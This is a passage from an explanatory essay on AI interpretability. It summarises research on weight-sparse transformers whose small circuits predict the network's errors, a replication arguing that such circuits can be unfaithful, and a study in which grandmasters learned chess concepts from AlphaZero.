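Networks can also become easier to interpret without becoming more human-like. In an ordinary transformer, each unit is connected to many others, so training tends to spread each concept over many units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand remained.

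Researchers at OpenAI trained these networks to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. An early neuron activates at any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. The network could still do the task when everything else was removed, but removing just the circuit severely damaged its performance.

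The researchers could use the circuit for closing lists to predict the network's mistakes. In Python, a simple list ends with one square bracket, and a list nested inside another ends with two. The network estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but the same two in 40 tokens average 0.05. The network should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one.

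People who understood the circuit correctly predicted where the system would fail, even with all its other components in place. This is the kind of success we would expect from the design argument. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Yet the circuit averages brackets over the page, which a programmer would be unlikely to do, since a programmer would match each opening bracket with a closing one. The circuit is readable because it has few parts and the researchers could work out what each one does.

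Sparsity reduces performance much more than the brain-based modules do. Sparse networks need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think their method will never be efficient enough to build a leading model. Making a network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its readability, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Closely examining each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and parts of the more complicated ones remained unclear.

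The researchers also tried to use a sparse network to explain an ordinary one, by training the two together with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network's activations, the ordinary network became much more likely to use the other type. If this works on larger networks, developers might be able to study one important behaviour, such as deception, without making the whole model sparse.

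A small circuit can still misrepresent the network it came from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication on ordinary English sentences, in which sparse networks again tended to have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, which was to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The network had no reason to have learned such a rule.

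Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full network got 81% right when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first name. Many of the circuits got almost all of these same-gender sentences wrong because they chose the opposite gender to the second name, which works only when the two people differ in gender.

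These failures count against the circuit-extraction method, not against sparse networks themselves. The replication also replaced missing activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues used average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists is less open to this objection because they confirmed it on the full network.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

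People may also be able to learn concepts from a system that does not think as they do. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, for example, never studied human games. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that chess players did not already have.

They compared AlphaZero's activations along the moves it preferred with those along worse alternatives, and treated each direction that separated the two as a candidate concept. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested whether that version then chose better moves in other positions. They also removed concepts that seemed to be present in human games.

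Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. Because the move AlphaZero preferred counted as correct, they had become better at predicting an unfamiliar system.

This is a more direct test of human understanding than any of the studies of human-like systems above, but it is very small. It had no comparison group that practised on other positions, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The players also had years of expertise to build on, and a beginner shown the same positions would probably have learned much less. The players learned from examples, so no one had to put the ideas into words.
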